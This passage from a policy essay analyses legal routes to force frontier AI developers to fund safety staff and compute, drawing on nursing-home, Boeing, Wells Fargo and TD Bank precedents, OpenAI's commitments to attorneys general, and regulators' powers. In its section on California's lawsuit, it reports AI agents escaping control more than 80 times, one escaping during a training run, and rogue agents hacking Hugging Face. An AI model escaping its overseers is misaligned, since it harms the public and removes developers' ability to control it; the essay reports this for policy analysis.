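A federal court in Iowa struck down the same minimum staffing numbers in June 2025, and in July Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until 30 September 2034. The Trump administration then dropped its appeals, ending the Texas appeal on 19 September (*American Health Care Association v. Kennedy*, Fifth Circuit, 2025) and the Iowa appeal on 3 October (*State of Kansas et al v. Kennedy*, Eighth Circuit, 2025). CMS withdrew the numbers in December, citing labour shortages and the risk that rural and tribal homes would close (*Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*, 2025).

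One part of the 2024 rule survived. Homes must still assess their residents' needs and the resources required to meet them, according to notices from the hospital association (AHA, *CMS repeals minimum staffing requirements*, 2025) and a nursing home association (VHCA, *CMS Issues Rule Repealing Minimum Staffing Mandate*, 2025). This assessment resembles the staffing baseline that a nuclear operator has to justify.

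### How explicit an AI statute would have to be

The Texas reasoning would cause trouble for several of the AI proposals. The statutes and rules in this table are invented.

| Wording of the statute | What the regulator does later | Likely result under the Texas reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% of compute for safety | Raises the minimum to 15% | Unlawful, because the legislature chose 5% |
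| Resources appropriate to the risks of the company's models | Requires 15% from every developer | Unlawful, because the rule ignores each company's risks |
| Resources appropriate to the risks of the company's models | Requires each developer to document the staff that each safety task needs | Lawful, because the rule fills in details |
| At least 5%, which the regulator may raise to as much as 25% for every developer | Raises the minimum to 15% | Lawful |

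The AI Futures Project's plan for a low minimum that rises later would require Congress to authorise the increase in advance or vote again. An adequacy duty is also a risky first step towards a numerical minimum, because a court could later read the duty as ruling one out.

Companies could also invoke the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for rules of great political or economic significance, such as those requiring billions of dollars in private spending. The Texas judge mentioned this doctrine but expressly declined to rule on it, although CMS later wrote that the court had relied on it. On the earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's safety compute, raising the safety share from 6% to 15% would redirect about $1.6 billion a year at that company alone. A statute should therefore name compute and minimum shares rather than rely on a general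 power to protect the public.

Two trial courts made these rulings about a federal agency, and no appeals court reviewed them. California's courts apply their own law to state agencies. But a developer facing a safety spending minimum in the billions would certainly make the same argument, and a lawsuit could easily outlast several generations of models.

### Challenges to a state law

If California's legislature set the number by statute, the law would avoid the question of agency power but raise constitutional questions. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the state's November plan on grounds of free speech, due process, and California's reach beyond its borders. These objections would apply differently to a safety-resource condition.

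A free speech challenge to a rule requiring ten monitors looks weak because the rule governs what a company does, but a duty to publish figures is more open to challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech, because this forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. A duty to report the number of staff or chips should be easier to defend because those numbers are facts. But a company could argue that calling 4% of its compute "safety research" commits it to the state's opinion of what safety is. That argument would be harder to make if the rule listed the specific tasks that count.

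California has a helpful precedent on interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let the state ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were elsewhere. That law applied to meat sold in California, whereas a minimum applied to a developer's worldwide research spending would be harder to connect to California customers. A careful drafter would therefore tie the condition to companies that offer frontier models in the state.

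Due process requires fair notice and usually a chance to be heard. An immediate shutdown order raises a much more serious due process concern than a staffing rule that gives the company 45 days to fill a vacancy. If a rule requires "adequate" resources without defining the term, a company could still object that it couldn't tell what the law required.

Congress could also preempt (override) state law. It rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in July 2025, and 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt in a defence bill that November, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a newer, narrower package by Obernolte and Trahan would preempt state laws on how companies build AI models. The preemption would last three years unless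 Congress renewed it, and states could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general consumer protection law.

This preemption would probably block Becker's bill, because a minimum safety share is a rule about how companies build models. A lawsuit under California's general law on unfair business practices would be much more likely to survive. Wiblin thinks preemption is unlikely soon, because it needs an act of Congress and voters have turned against AI.

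### Conditions on public money

The nursing home staffing numbers were conditions on public funding. Homes can refuse Medicare money, though 97.8% take it. The nursing home case shows that an agency needs authority from Congress for each term it attaches, even to its own payments. Where that authority is clear, conditions can closely regulate how an organisation treats its staff. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the health secretary require workers to be vaccinated at facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money, because Congress had authorised conditions for patients' health and safety.

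Free speech protections also limit funding conditions. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive funding to fight HIV. The government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the programme.

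A federal department buying AI agents could require the supplier to keep two people monitoring them at all hours with little legal risk. A demand that the supplier publicly endorse the government's view of AI risk would probably fail. The legal risk of requiring a safety team across the whole business falls between these two, and would be much lower if a statute backed the requirement.

### What orders after misconduct have achieved

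Once a company has broken the law, prosecutors and regulators can often obtain terms that no legislature has imposed on its industry. The aircraft maker Boeing, for example, agreed to a minimum level of spending.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with misleading regulators about a flight-control system, but agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and took steps to comply with anti-fraud laws. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken this agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

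The plea deal would have required Boeing, as a condition of probation, to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. A Justice Department court filing (2024) described this as an increase of about 75% in average yearly spending. Over three years, $455 million is about $152 million a year, so Boeing must previously have spent roughly $87 million a year. An outside monitor would also have overseen the company and filed public summaries.

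The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal, partly because of how the government would choose the monitor. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to drop the charge. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists a new fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for victims' families and the same $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. Richer's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution* reports that a consultant retained by Boeing replaced the monitor. O'Connor thought the new terms failed to secure the necessary accountability but concluded that the law didn't let a judge block them. An appeals court left the dismissal in place in March 2026 and refused to reconsider in May.

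The spending term is loosely drafted. Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* asked whether increases Boeing had already made would count towards the $455 million, and how many years the company had to spend it. Boeing answered the second question in a financial filing, which gives the end of the agreement as the deadline. The sum also covers compliance, safety and quality together, so Boeing could spend most of it on whichever it found most useful. None of this shows whether the money made aircraft safer.

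Bank regulators have used a stronger sanction. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The cap was to remain until the bank improved its governance and controls, and the Federal Reserve lifted it in June 2025.

In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its controls against money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that managers had held the compliance budget roughly flat while the business and its risks grew. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, capped the combined assets of TD's two American banks at $434 billion. It also required their boards to certify, before paying dividends, that they had put enough money and staff into fixing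 the controls.

That last term could suit a frontier developer well. Few AI developers pay dividends, but they all want to start their next training run. A regulator could require the board to certify, before each large run, that the safety teams have the staff and compute set out in the company's own plan. A false certificate would expose the directors to personal liability, which should make them ask more questions.

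### Fines, monitors and growth limits

Suppose a developer could repair its monitoring for $200 million and expects to earn an extra $3 billion a year by expanding. Once it has paid a $500 million fine, it has no new reason to hurry with the repair unless it expects another fine. A limit on its growth until the repair is finished would cost it $250 million in lost earnings each month.

An outside monitor who spends three years inside a company can find out whether the new staff are any good, information that a fine doesn't provide. But the monitor usually reports to a prosecutor, who may lose interest or get a new boss, as Boeing's case shows.

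A growth limit stops the danger from increasing while a company makes repairs. For an AI developer, the equivalent of an asset cap would be a cap on compute or on the number of agents it runs. Customers would lose service, and rivals, who may be no safer, would gain business. Wells Fargo spent seven years under its asset cap, which suggests that even an expensive penalty doesn't produce quick repairs at a large organisation. An AI developer held at its current size for that long would no longer be at the frontier, so the regulator would come under heavy pressure to lift the cap early. Allowing more compute each month as the company fills each post might be easier to defend.

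### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, which gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California unusual power over it. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. Either could have tried to block OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

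The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed in October 2025 not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization, in return for commitments that mainly concern authority. When making safety decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. These terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

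The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also contains something close to a duty to provide adequate resources. The company must give the non-profit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources that it reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about the amount, the non-profit's board decides, and the company can't end the arrangement without the non-profit's consent. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes between OpenAI and the attorney general.

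On paper this is stronger than the EU Code's duty, because the body that needs the resources also decides what is enough. But it covers the non-profit's needs, not the size of the company's own safety teams, and it sets no minimum. Nearly all the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, so mostly the same people would be on both sides of a dispute.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed the restructuring, reviewed the results in September. Kolter had testified in court that the committee twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. But the group found no public evidence that the non-profit employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The committee's members are part-time directors. About a month before the deadline, OpenAI also hadn't named the second director who would serve only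 the non-profit.

The group wants OpenAI's first yearly report on its mission to include figures for the committee's funding, staff and access to technology. The memorandum requires a public report but not those figures. California's attorney general could ask for them at the quarterly meetings the memorandum provides for, and has more reason to do so since the attack on Hugging Face.

The two states probably won't have as much leverage again. They could demand a great deal while OpenAI needed their agreement, yet they accepted a duty on OpenAI that specifies no number. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before some later changes, such as a change of control, but the memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto.

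### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

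The civil penalties could be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every affected customer, but the court's order matters more than the penalties.

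A court order could well include resource conditions. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, which would need staff. One allegation directly concerns staffing. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run. The company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before a human reviewer stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A judge who accepts that account could order OpenAI to keep someone on duty who can stop any run within ten minutes.

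A settlement might go further. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it is "investing significantly more" in stopping misaligned behaviour. Bonta could ask for a figure and a deadline, as Boeing's prosecutors did. But in 2025 he told The San Francisco Standard that the state cared about the outcome and left "the how" to OpenAI (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). If he still holds that view, he might prefer limiting escapes to requiring a minimum number of monitors.

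### The Federal Trade Commission and the EU AI Office

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. It has demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported in October 2026 that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, not an AI-specific law.

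A settlement could include a resource condition, though the inquiry doesn't. The FTC's data security settlements often require a company to name someone responsible for a security programme and pay for regular outside assessments, sometimes for 20 years. The FTC could also use its power to act against deception to enforce some public promises. If a company advertised that a fifth of its compute went to safety but the real share was much smaller, the FTC could argue that it had deceived customers, provided the claim mattered to them. But this, like SB 53, would give companies a reason not to publish figures.

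Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the AI Act. A developer with €40 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Article 93 also lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission could use the same article to secure a resource condition. It can first hold talks with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers to reduce the risk. A developer that wanted to keep its model on sale could offer, say, 25 monitors and a fixed share of compute for monitoring. The Commission could then enforce those numbers, even though the Code specifies only "appropriate" resources. Such a deal would bind only that company, and the AI Office would need enough expertise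 to judge whether 25 monitors was a serious offer.

### Making chips conditional on safety

A government could also set conditions on access to advanced chips, which every frontier developer needs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of these chips only if it joins a safety regime that includes risk assessments before training, security standards and audits of data centres. An international agency would check each country's regime, and countries without an approved one couldn't import the chips.

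Belfield argues that this is feasible because only about five to ten companies can afford frontier training, and many steps in making the chips depend on one to three suppliers. Belfield doesn't propose a minimum safety share, but a government could add one. For instance, it could approve the purchase of 100,000 chips on condition that the company use 15,000 of them for safety work and let auditors read the logs.

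Withholding chips works much like the cap on Wells Fargo, in that the developer keeps what it has but can't grow. Because the government doesn't have to shut anything down, the threat is believable, but it is also weaker against a company that already owns a million chips or finds ways to train good models with fewer. Belfield accepts that the proposal would be much less persuasive if progress came to depend less on computing power.

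The United States already controls exports of advanced chips, so it could attach safety terms to sales abroad fairly soon. Export controls don't cover domestic sales, such as Nvidia selling chips to an American company in Texas, so conditions on those sales would need a new statute. After the nursing home case, Congress should state explicitly in that statute that the regulator may require safety staff or compute. China makes its own AI chips and could stay outside the regime, but its developers would lose access to better chips.

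### Whether developers could move

The usual objection to a state rule is that developers would leave, and California has a lot to lose if they do. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies there raised $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. In the 2025 memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, but only as far as its directors' legal duties allow, and it can leave after giving 21 days' notice.

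However, a company wouldn't escape much by moving its headquarters to Texas. Wiblin points out that California's rules can apply, within limits, to companies that merely do business in the state, and that a developer couldn't move all its researchers in a few months. To avoid a properly drafted law, it would also have to give up its Californian customers. The more realistic threat is that a developer could move gradually, by putting its next office and its next thousand jobs elsewhere. Legislators might soften the law to prevent that.

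Moving abroad would be harder, because a developer that left for a country with no AI rules would still want to sell in Europe, where the AI Act applies to foreign companies too. It would also need American chips, which the US government could refuse to export. That power would help California only if the federal government wanted the state's rules to work, and in 2026 the president opposed new AI rules.
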